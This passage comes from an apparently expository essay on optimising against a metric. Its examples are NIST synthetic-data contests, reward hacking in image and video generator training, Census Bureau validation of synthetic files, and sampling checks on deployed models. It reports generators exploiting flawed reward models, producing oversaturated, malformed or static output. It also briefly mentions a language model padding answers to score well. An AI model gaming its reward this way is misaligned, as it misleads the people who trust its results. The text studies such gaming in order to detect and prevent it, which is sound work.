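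The organisers set negative scores to 0 and treated any synthetic share below one in a million as one in a million. The measure penalises errors lightly, so a file whose shares are always wrong by a factor of two still scores 0.90.

The third match added a test based on a realistic use of census data. The organisers compared each city's income inequality in the two files, and how the cities ranked by the pay gap between men and women. The three measures had equal weight.

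### How closely the winners fitted the rule

The team pfr won the first two matches, with 781,953 and 748,427 points, and McKenna won the third with 902,307. Li, Zhang and Wang, who came second in all three, report in *DPSyn* (2021) that the top four methods in the final match all worked from marginals. These methods choose some small tables, add noise to their counts and generate records that fit the noisy tables, so they preserve the kind of statistic that the k-marginal score measures. An entry based on a generative adversarial network, which doesn't work from tables, came fifth with 541,494.

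Teams also tailored their programs to the details of the scoring rule. Li and colleagues spent much of their time choosing tables that would score well on the practice data. The pay measure counted for a third of the score but used only three of the 98 columns, so they gave those columns a larger share of the privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues note that this measure was relatively easy, because a program could do well on it by getting a single table of wages by sex and city right.

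Favouring one table adds little noise to each of the others. Suppose an agency divides its budget equally among 100 tables, then gives one of them a third of the total. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to a table's share, as in TopDown, the standard deviation of the noise in the favoured table shrinks by a factor of almost 6, while in each of the other 99 it grows by only 22 per cent. An increase that small is hard to notice in any single statistic outside the score.

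### How the entries did on other measures

*Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* reports how the entries did on measures that the rule left out. The table shows the second match at ε = 0.1. The first column of results is each team's average error on the two announced measures. The second is the average p-value from tests that compare each categorical column in the synthetic and original files, where 1 is best. The third shows how well a logistic regression on single columns separated synthetic records from original ones, where 0 is best and 1 means complete separation.

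| Team | Announced measures (error) | Single columns (p-value) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfr | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| DPSyn | 0.28 | below 0.01 | 0.89 |
| PrivBayes | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| McKenna | 0.36 | below 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Gardn999 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The winner had the smallest error on the announced measures, but its synthetic records were the easiest to tell from real ones. PrivBayes, which finished third and did not choose its tables by hand, reproduced single columns far better than any other entry. At ε = 1, pfr reproduced single columns about as well as PrivBayes, but the logistic regression still separated pfr's records completely from the real ones.

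The p-values make the contrast look larger than it is. In a file of about 300,000 records, a difference too small to matter to most users can produce a p-value near zero. The single-column errors can't have been very large, because an accurate three-column table has accurate totals for each column. Small errors in many columns can still add up to make a record easy to detect.

In the third match, McKenna's entry led on nearly every measure of overall resemblance, including the unannounced ones, so designing for the announced score produced data that were better in general. The results were different for two regressions from published research on the 1940 census. The next table gives the results at ε = 8, with the confidence interval overlap for each regression.

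| Team | Place | Pay measure (error) | Overlap, regression 1 | Overlap, regression 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenna | 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| DPSyn | 2 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| PrivBayes | 3 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Gardn999 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| UCLANESL | 5 | 0.25 | 0.52 | none |

The top two teams were far more accurate than the others on the announced pay measure, but Gardn999 did best on both regressions. Its program searched the whole dataset for strong correlations and did not favour particular tables. The study concludes that agencies that don't know how people will use their data should do the same. Two regressions are weak evidence for this, especially as a few bad synthetic files can change the averages a lot. UCLANESL, the adversarial network, has no result for the second regression because the outcome column in its synthetic data never varied, which is an extreme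 case of narrowing.

Luck probably had little effect on the results. The organisers repeated the final scoring until its random variation was smaller than the gaps between teams, and they used data from places or years the teams had not practised on.

### Legitimate design or gaming

It was legitimate for the teams to design their programs to score well. NIST published the scoring rule for that purpose, and the programs also had to work on new data and pass an expert review. A useful test of legitimacy is whether the people who set a score would still be satisfied if they knew how a competitor had achieved it. NIST's organisers knew how the winning methods worked and praised their quality. A language model that scores well by padding its answers fails the test, because people who asked for a helpful answer would not be satisfied if they knew.

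The trade-off arose because the rule gave a third of the marks to three columns. Ridgeway and colleagues' claim that random tests made it "impossible" to gain by favouring particular columns holds for the k-marginal score and the measure added in the second match, but not for the pay measure, which always used the same three columns. Random tests also don't stop a team from favouring three-column tables in general over other kinds of statistic.

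The skills carried over to other work. After the contest, McKenna and colleagues built a version that chooses its tables automatically, under differential privacy and without practice data. It did about as well as the winning version. NIST held another contest in 2020 and 2021, using records that can trace a person's location over time, and lists McKenna and the DPSyn group among the winners.

### Training an image generator on different rewards

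The NIST teams wrote programs that a panel could read and question. Reinforcement learning changes the model directly, and nobody reviews the resulting strategy.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. One copy used HPS, the preference model that Ba and colleagues also used. Another used an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and a third used a language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. A fourth used HPS and the detector together. The researchers tracked eight measures for each copy during training.

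Each reward mostly improved the measures most like itself. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well. They became brightly coloured and oversaturated, and after about 1,200 steps the measures began to collapse. Training on the detector or the language model produced images that contained the right objects more reliably, but the scenes became simpler and less varied, and the aesthetic scores fell.

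All four copies also produced malformed images, such as people with duplicated limbs or a human body that merged into a bear's head. To find out why no reward had prevented this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one to be free of such faults and the other to contain them. Guessing would pick the fault-free image half the time. HPS scored it higher in 53 per cent of pairs, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The best of the eight existing reward models picked the fault-free image in 68 per cent of pairs, while one designed to measure image quality did so in only 39 per cent, so it tended to score the faulty image higher.

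Training can exploit these scorer errors. A reward that merely fails to detect malformed limbs doesn't push the generator towards them, but it also doesn't stop them if they come with something that raises the score.

Training was not harmful overall. On WISE, a separate benchmark, every trained copy beat the original model on matching the prompt, realism and aesthetics. A generator can exploit its reward and still end up better than it was, so a developer who finds damage also has to measure how much there is.

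### A video model with a fixed reward

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded three of the four signs in one training run. The generator was Wan2.1, a diffusion model that makes short videos. Turning each unfinished video into images for scoring is slow, so their reward model scores the generator's internal representation directly. They trained this reward model on pairs of better and worse videos, then kept it fixed.

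When the generator trained on this reward alone, the videos began to blur at around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. The researchers then anchored the generator to real data by also continuing to train it to reproduce real videos. The table shows the anchored run. Spread compares the variety of generated videos with that of real ones, using the reward model's representations. The last column is the average score of generated videos minus that of real ones.

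| Step | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency | Spread | Generated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

The reward rose steadily while the motion score fell by more than half. Subject consistency, which measures whether a person or object looks the same throughout the video, improved slightly. A developer who tracked only consistency would have thought the training was working, but consistency is easy to achieve when little moves.

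Narrowing was the earlier warning sign, since most of it had happened by step 500, when image quality had fallen by less than one point. The reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones even before training, so a gap alone was weak evidence of a problem. The useful sign was the gap's growth, which came almost entirely from rising scores for generated videos, since the real videos' scores hardly changed.

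With the anchor, image quality fell by less than four points in 1,000 steps, whereas without it the videos were useless after 100. But the reward still pushed the model towards stillness, and training on real videos was too weak to counteract it.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

A more common safeguard, which DISCO-TAB also uses, is to penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that this mostly slows reward hacking. The penalised model's reward rose more slowly, but once it reached the same level as an unpenalised model's, the images showed similar faults. They judged the faults by eye and gave no measurements.

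A simple calculation suggests why. The penalty has a weight β, as RLSyn's entropy term does, and the optimal generator multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with 90 per cent ordinary outputs, 9 per cent good ones and 1 per cent flawed ones that the scorer overrates. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1.

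| β | Good outputs | Flawed outputs | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 84% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

Training with a strong penalty improves the model, but training with a weak one makes it much worse, even though the average reward is higher. The penalty contains no information about which outputs are flawed. Training without a penalty passes through exactly the same distributions that different penalty strengths produce, provided each update multiplies every output's probability by exp(step size × reward) and then rescales. In this simple case, choosing the penalty strength β is the same as choosing when to stop. Real training follows this pattern only roughly, but the pattern fits what Liang and colleagues saw.

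The penalty is still useful because it makes training slower and easier to interrupt. A developer should choose its weight using a measure of quality other than the reward, because choosing by the reward would always lead to a weaker penalty.

### Using several rewards

A second reward can penalise flaws that the first does not measure. Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement. The generator learned to leave out the background. When they added HPS as a second reward, it kept the objects and produced fuller scenes. They found that the extra reward delayed hacking and made it less severe, but that the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough.

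Adding other rewards also slowed progress on the original goal. In the same number of training rounds, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 0.976 on GenEval when that was the only reward, and 0.924 when GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well the image matches the prompt had equal weight.

Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier, but the images were still oversaturated and malformed, because neither reward reliably detects malformed bodies. They then built a reward to detect them, using about 200 labelled images to find a good instruction for a vision-language model. With that instruction, the model picked the better image in 80 per cent of the test pairs. The table shows how adding this reward changed the results on WISE.

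| Training reward | Matches prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| HPS and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| HPS, detector and fault reward | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The fault reward improved realism far more than the detector had, but it made aesthetics somewhat worse. A second reward should therefore target a fault that someone has already seen in the output. Adding more general-purpose scorers may not help, since they can all miss the same faults, and poor ones can make the result worse, as Ba and colleagues' experiment suggested.

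### Retraining the reward model

If a generator moves to outputs that the reward model has never seen, the developer can train the reward model on them. RLSyn does this with its discriminator. Su and colleagues' method, CORE, updates the reward model ten times for every update of the generator, using the generator's latest videos, and has three further safeguards:

- The reward model also learns to rank good real videos above poor real ones. Without this, it might learn only to recognise generated videos, which is a different skill from judging quality.
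- The generator earns nothing extra for scoring higher than a comparable real video. This resembles aiming for a pMSE ratio of 1 instead of 0.
- Two anchors hold the generator close to real data. One is the continued training on real videos, and the other keeps its videos similar to good real ones in the reward model's internal representation.

The researchers also tested a version that retrained the reward model but gave the generator a fixed target score and left out the second anchor. The average in the table covers six quality measures, including the two shown.

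| Version | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 68 | 68 | 81.38 |
| Retrained reward, fewer safeguards | 300 | 90 | 64 | 83.60 |
| Retrained reward, fewer safeguards | 400 | 78 | 66 | 82.67 |
| Retrained reward, fewer safeguards | 750 | 19 | 62 | 73.42 |
| CORE | 600 | 87 | 64 | 84.05 |

Retraining alone did not prevent the collapse. One possible reason, given in Wang and colleagues' survey, is that a model and its scorer that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

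CORE avoided the collapse, and the gap between its scores for generated and real videos stayed near zero. But its gains were modest. On the full version of the benchmark, it scored 84.92, compared with 83.96 for the original model and 84.78 for the best earlier method. Its image quality was lower than the original model's. The large gain in motion is not fully independent evidence, because the reward model was trained to give low scores to poor videos, and the researchers mention static or unstable motion as examples of what made videos poor.

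### Stopping early

The version with fewer safeguards averaged 83.60 at step 300, almost as good as CORE's 84.05. Stopping there would have given most of the benefit with a simpler method. Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping, even with several rewards.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the reward may still be rising, as it was at step 1,000 in the anchored video run. The developer has to base the decision on a measure outside the reward, such as the motion score in that run. Variety and the scores of real outputs are also easy to track, and a fall in variety may come before any visible loss of quality.

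Stopping training when the results look best also makes the result depend partly on luck again. The average at step 300 looks good partly because it was picked as the highest of the three in the table, so a version chosen this way still needs a test on held-back measures.

The checks have to be frequent too. When Su and colleagues trained the version with fewer safeguards at a higher learning rate, its motion score fell from 71 at step 400, slightly above the original model's, to 17 by step 450.

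## Checking results against the original data after release

Before releasing a synthetic file, an agency can test only the analyses it thinks of. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) describes a synthetic file of US federal employees' records. The researchers asked experts and government staff which analyses people were likely to run, compared their results on the synthetic and original data, and used the differences to improve the synthesis. They could still check only some of the analyses that might interest users.

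Some agencies let users check their results against the original data after release. In a *validation service*, agency staff run the user's code on the original data and return the results. In a *verification service*, the user learns only how close the synthetic result is to the original one.

### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The US Census Bureau has offered validation for more than a decade with the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The original data link a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, to tax records of wages and Social Security records of benefits. The link lets researchers compare the earnings people reported with those on their tax forms, but it also makes the original file too revealing to publish. The latest version of the synthetic file, from 2018, has four copies and covers about 783,000 people.

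The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, last revised in July 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies with a short description of the project and a list of variables. The Bureau checks only that the file contains the data the project needs, and generally expects to approve applications within five business days.
2. The researcher downloads the synthetic files and develops the analysis on their own computer.
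3. Once the code runs without errors, the researcher sends the Bureau a memo listing the results they want, then uploads the code and the synthetic results.
4. Staff run the code on the original data. If it fails, they send it back for correction.
5. Staff check that the results don't reveal anything about individuals. The researcher must already have followed the Bureau's rules on rounding and disclosure.
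6. Staff email the approved results to the researcher.

The Bureau offers the service for free, as resources permit. A simple request can take as little as seven business days, but the Bureau doesn't guarantee a deadline and processes uploads only twice a month. It also limits how much output it will validate for each project, so it advises researchers to submit only their final results. It strongly urges them not to publish anything from the synthetic file without validation.

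### How often the synthetic file gives the right answer

Researchers who use the service rarely publish their synthetic results alongside the validated ones, so Stanley and Totty (2024) made the comparison themselves in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*. Both work at the Census Bureau and had helped to run the service. They applied the same analyses to the synthetic and original data and produced more than 500 statistics about earnings. Some were descriptive, such as medians, and others came from regressions, many of which repeated published studies.

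The median difference between the synthetic and original results was 8 per cent for the descriptive statistics. Medians were nearly identical in the two files, while means and measures of spread, which depend more on extreme earnings, were less accurate. For the regressions, the median difference was 24 per cent. Excluding a single study of disability benefits lowered it to 12 per cent.

The table shows whether a researcher would have drawn the same conclusion from both files for each of 94 of the regression coefficients. The conclusion is the same if the coefficient is statistically significant with the same sign in both, or not significant in either.

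| Result in the synthetic file | Coefficients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 59 | 63% |
| Significant relationship lost | 31 | 33% |
| False relationship added | 2 | 2% |
| Significant relationship reversed | 2 | 2% |

The coefficients had the same sign in the synthetic and original data in 79 per cent of cases. Only 52 per cent of the synthetic confidence intervals overlapped the original ones at all, even though the synthetic intervals were about twice as wide on average. The extra width allows for random differences between the synthetic copies, but not for an error that all four copies share. The samples were also large, which made the original intervals narrow and so easier for the synthetic intervals to miss.

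Stanley and Totty see these figures as a lower bound on what future synthetic data can achieve. The Bureau created the first version of the file in 2003, and newer methods, such as decision trees, can be more accurate. Stanley and Totty also counted every difference as an error in the synthetic file, although the original data contain mistakes too. However, they focused on well-known relationships, which may be easier to reproduce than the weaker ones researchers hope to discover.

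### Why some analyses did much worse

The least accurate regressions were those that followed the same people over time and those that added data from outside the file.

A within-person analysis compares each person's earnings in different years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as ability. In two regressions without this adjustment, an extra year of schooling raised earnings by 9.2 and 10.5 per cent in the original data, and by 7.0 and 9.3 per cent in the synthetic data. In a within-person regression, the effect was 7.7 per cent in the original data but only 4.2 per cent in the synthetic data. More elaborate models of this kind produced ten estimates that were all positive and significant in the original data, but only one of them was positive and significant in the synthetic data.

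Stanley and Totty think the likely cause is that the synthesiser modelled the level of earnings in each year instead of the change from one year to the next. A small error in the correlation between years can greatly distort the changes. Suppose earnings have the same variance every year and a correlation of 0.9 between one year and the next. The variance of the yearly change is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times the variance of earnings. If the correlation in the synthetic data is 0.8, the variance of the change doubles to 0.4 times the variance of earnings, even if the distribution of earnings in each year is exactly right. In the actual files, the standard deviation of a person's earnings over time was on average about twice as large in the synthetic data as in the original.

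This weakness matters most for research on earnings dynamics, or how people's earnings rise and fall over their lives. Carr, Wiemers and Moffitt (2025) compare the two files in more depth for that one topic in *Using Synthetic Data to Estimate Earnings Dynamics*.

To test how well the synthetic data worked with outside data, Stanley and Totty added each state's minimum wage to the records of teenagers. Teenagers' wages rose with the minimum wage in the original data but showed no relationship to it in the synthetic data, because the synthesiser had not used minimum wages. The minimum wage depends only on the state and the year, which are both in the file, so a synthesiser that got teenagers' wages right for every state and year would have preserved the relationship anyway. But a model of hundreds of variables has to simplify, and differences between such small groups are easily lost.

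A third failure came from how the synthesiser handled dates of birth. Americans born early in the year have historically reached school-leaving age with less schooling, so economists use the quarter of birth to estimate how schooling affects earnings. In the original data, this method gives a 22 per cent increase in earnings for each extra year of school. In the synthetic data, it gives 11 to 13 per cent, which is not statistically significant. The synthesiser's model of education treated the date of birth as a continuous number, so it could not represent differences between seasons.

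These patterns have exceptions, so a user can't tell from the type of analysis alone whether a result will be accurate. For example, one within-person analysis estimated how the Vietnam War draft lotteries affected the later earnings of men whose birthdays made them eligible. Relative to other men's, their earnings fell by 11.43 per cent in the original data and 11.65 per cent in the synthetic data.

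### What validation caught, and who used it

The validation service's best-known success is a study of couples by Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan (2015). In other datasets, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife began to earn more than half of their joint income. The synthetic file showed no sudden drop, but the drop appeared when the Bureau ran the code on the original data, and the researchers published the validated result. The preliminary draft *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server* (Vilhuber and Abowd, 2015) adds that the Bureau used the case to improve the next version of the file.

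Bertrand and her colleagues had reason to doubt the synthetic result because it disagreed with their other data. Most researchers with a new idea have no such warning. If they see no effect in the synthetic file, they may drop the idea and never request validation. Of the 35 wrong conclusions in Stanley and Totty's comparison, 31 were missed effects like this. Validation is therefore much better at preventing the publication of false findings than at recovering true ones that the synthetic data hid.

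The Bureau has offered the same check for the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, an experimental file about business establishments, such as individual shops and factories. According to the Bureau, the file has 21 million records covering 1976 to 2000. *Developing Synthetic Microdata Through Machine Learning for Firm-Level Business Surveys* (Cisneros, Wojan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't include locations or information about the firms that own the establishments. The Bureau's *Analytic Validity* warns that the database "has not been fully validated", because checking every relationship was not feasible, and encourages users to request validation before they publish.

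*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* uses this database as an example of how researchers can explore synthetic data and then ask the Bureau to run the final analysis. Vilhuber and Abowd counted 79 projects up to August 2015, and researchers had requested this validation for only five. In three of those five, the researchers had asked for more results than the disclosure rules allowed. Some of the other 74 projects may have been unfinished or only for teaching, so the lack of a request does not always mean that researchers failed to check their results.

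Vilhuber and Abowd compared synthetic and original results for four requests. The average confidence interval overlap was 0.87 for one request, but only 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10 for the others. Four requests are too few to judge the whole database, but they show that a user's synthetic results could match the original ones either very well or very poorly.

### What each answer costs

Validation takes a lot of staff time. Stanley and Totty explain in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* that Bureau employees vetted the code, ran it and reviewed the output by hand. Code often broke because a file was missing or the Bureau had a different version of the software. They think the Bureau could automate several of these steps, for example by having researchers package their code with everything it needs to run. Without such changes, they say, the Bureau would have difficulty offering the service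 to many more people.

*Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) proposes synthetic files that users can analyse as if they were simple random samples. The original survey may have sampled some groups more heavily than others, so users may need to write a second version of their code, with survey weights, to check their results against the original data.

Waiting a few weeks for validation is much easier for researchers than the main alternative, which is getting direct access to the original records at a secure data centre. Cisneros and colleagues report that the United States has 34 such centres. Applicants must pass a background check that takes three to four months, and must have lived in the country for three of the past five years.

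Each validated result also reveals a little about the people in the original data. Suppose a researcher learns that 50 people earn $40,000 on average, and that 49 of them earn $39,000 on average. The remaining person must earn 50 × $40,000 − 49 × $39,000, or $89,000. If the agency rounds both averages to the nearest $100, the answer is still correct to within about $5,000. Each average might look harmless alone, and two different researchers might have requested them. So an agency has to keep track of everything it has released and limit the total.

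Verification can also have this problem, even though the agency never releases the original estimate, because a user may be able to work it out from a precise measure of closeness. Suppose the synthetic estimate is 5, the standard error is 1 in both files and the service reports a confidence interval overlap of 0.75. The standardised difference must then be 0.98, so the original estimate is either 4.02 or 5.98. The user can find out which by repeating the query with a second synthetic copy. If the estimate in that copy is 5.4 and the standard error is again 1, the overlap will be 0.65 if the original estimate is 4.02 and 0.85 if it is 5.98.

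The agency could give vaguer answers, such as whether the estimates differ by more than 10 per cent, but these are less useful. Verification also doesn't save much work, since somebody still has to run the code on the original data. Stanley and Totty expect that researchers will have to wait, and that the agency will have to use staff time and give up some privacy. A user whose result fails verification still doesn't know the right answer. Bertrand and her colleagues would have learned that their synthetic graph was wrong, but not that the original data contained a sharp drop.

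### An error that users found without the agency's help

In 2010, Alexander, Davern and Stevenson reported in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* that several of the Census Bureau's public files had serious errors in their data on older people. The files contained individual records from the 2000 census and two large surveys. The Bureau had altered some values to protect respondents, though the files were not fully synthetic.

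The researchers found the errors by comparing the files with the Bureau's published tables. Each record has a weight, the number of people it represents. Adding up the weights of all the 70-year-old women, for example, gives an estimate of how many there are in the country, which should be close to the number in the table. For people aged 65 and over, the two figures differed by as much as 15 per cent for some combinations of age and sex.

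Employment rates were wrong too. The altered files showed too few people near retirement age in the labour force and too many at older ages. One would expect this if the protection had mixed up people's ages, because some people listed as 66 would really be 75, and vice versa. The cause was a mistake in how the Bureau had applied its disclosure protection.

Anyone could have made the comparison as soon as the files came out, since it required no confidential data, but researchers had been using some of the files for years by the time it was made. The method also works only for facts that the agency has published in another form. If the protection had distorted the relationship between pensions and health, and no published table covered both, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

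### Which arrangements held up

| Arrangement | What it caught | What it missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of the household file | The missing drop in the study of couples | Results that nobody submitted | Staff time, a wait of at least a week and some privacy |
| Validation of the business file | Poor agreement in three of four requests | Most projects, because few users asked | Similar for each request |
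| Verification | Can show that a result is far off | The correct result | Nearly as much as validation |
| Comparison with published tables | Wrong ages in public files | Anything the tables don't cover | Very little, but errors lasted for years |

Validation was the most reliable protection for the results that people submitted, because it replaces a doubtful answer with one from the original data. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary. The business database offered validation, but most of its projects never used it. An agency could require validation before publication, but it would then need enough staff to handle every request.

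An agency should also run its own broad comparison, as Stanley and Totty did, to cover analyses that no user has submitted. Researchers can then see which kinds of results to distrust, including apparent findings of no effect. Publishing one summary of hundreds of comparisons takes less staff time and reveals less about the original data than answering the same questions one by one. Ideally the agency would do this soon after releasing the synthetic data. The Bureau's household file was about two decades old before anyone made such a broad comparison.

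Comparing a file with published tables takes so little effort that every agency should do it before release, and users should repeat it. It is a poor substitute for the other checks, because people mostly want individual records to study relationships that aren't in any table.

### Checking a trained model in use

Once people start using a trained model, they will make requests that its developer never tested. The developer can draw a random sample of this real use and judge it by a measure that played no part in the reward. If a coding agent was rewarded for passing tests, experienced programmers could review its finished work, or the developer could count how many of its changes a team later had to undo. If a model summarises medical notes and its reward came from a model of people's preferences, a doctor could summarise the same notes before seeing the model's version.

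The sample should be random rather than drawn from complaints, because a user who gets a plausible but wrong answer has no reason to report it. Voluntary validation has the same weakness, since a researcher who sees no effect in synthetic data has no reason to request it.

A random sample of moderate size can miss rare failures. If reviewers find no failures among n cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 cases, that limit is 1 per cent, or up to 10,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million requests a day. The developer should therefore sample more heavily from the kinds of use where a failure would do the most harm, and adjust for this when estimating the overall rate.

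Developers can also compare totals with known facts, as the researchers did with the census files. For example, if a model decides insurance claims, the company can compare the model's approval rate for each age group with the rate when human staff decided. A large difference is a reason to investigate that age group, though it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. This check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to read individual cases.

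Reviewing individual cases may expose confidential conversations or medical notes to the reviewers. The developer can reduce this risk by removing names, limiting who sees each case and publishing only overall results. Like any held-back check, the reviewers' judgements stop being independent once the developer trains on them.
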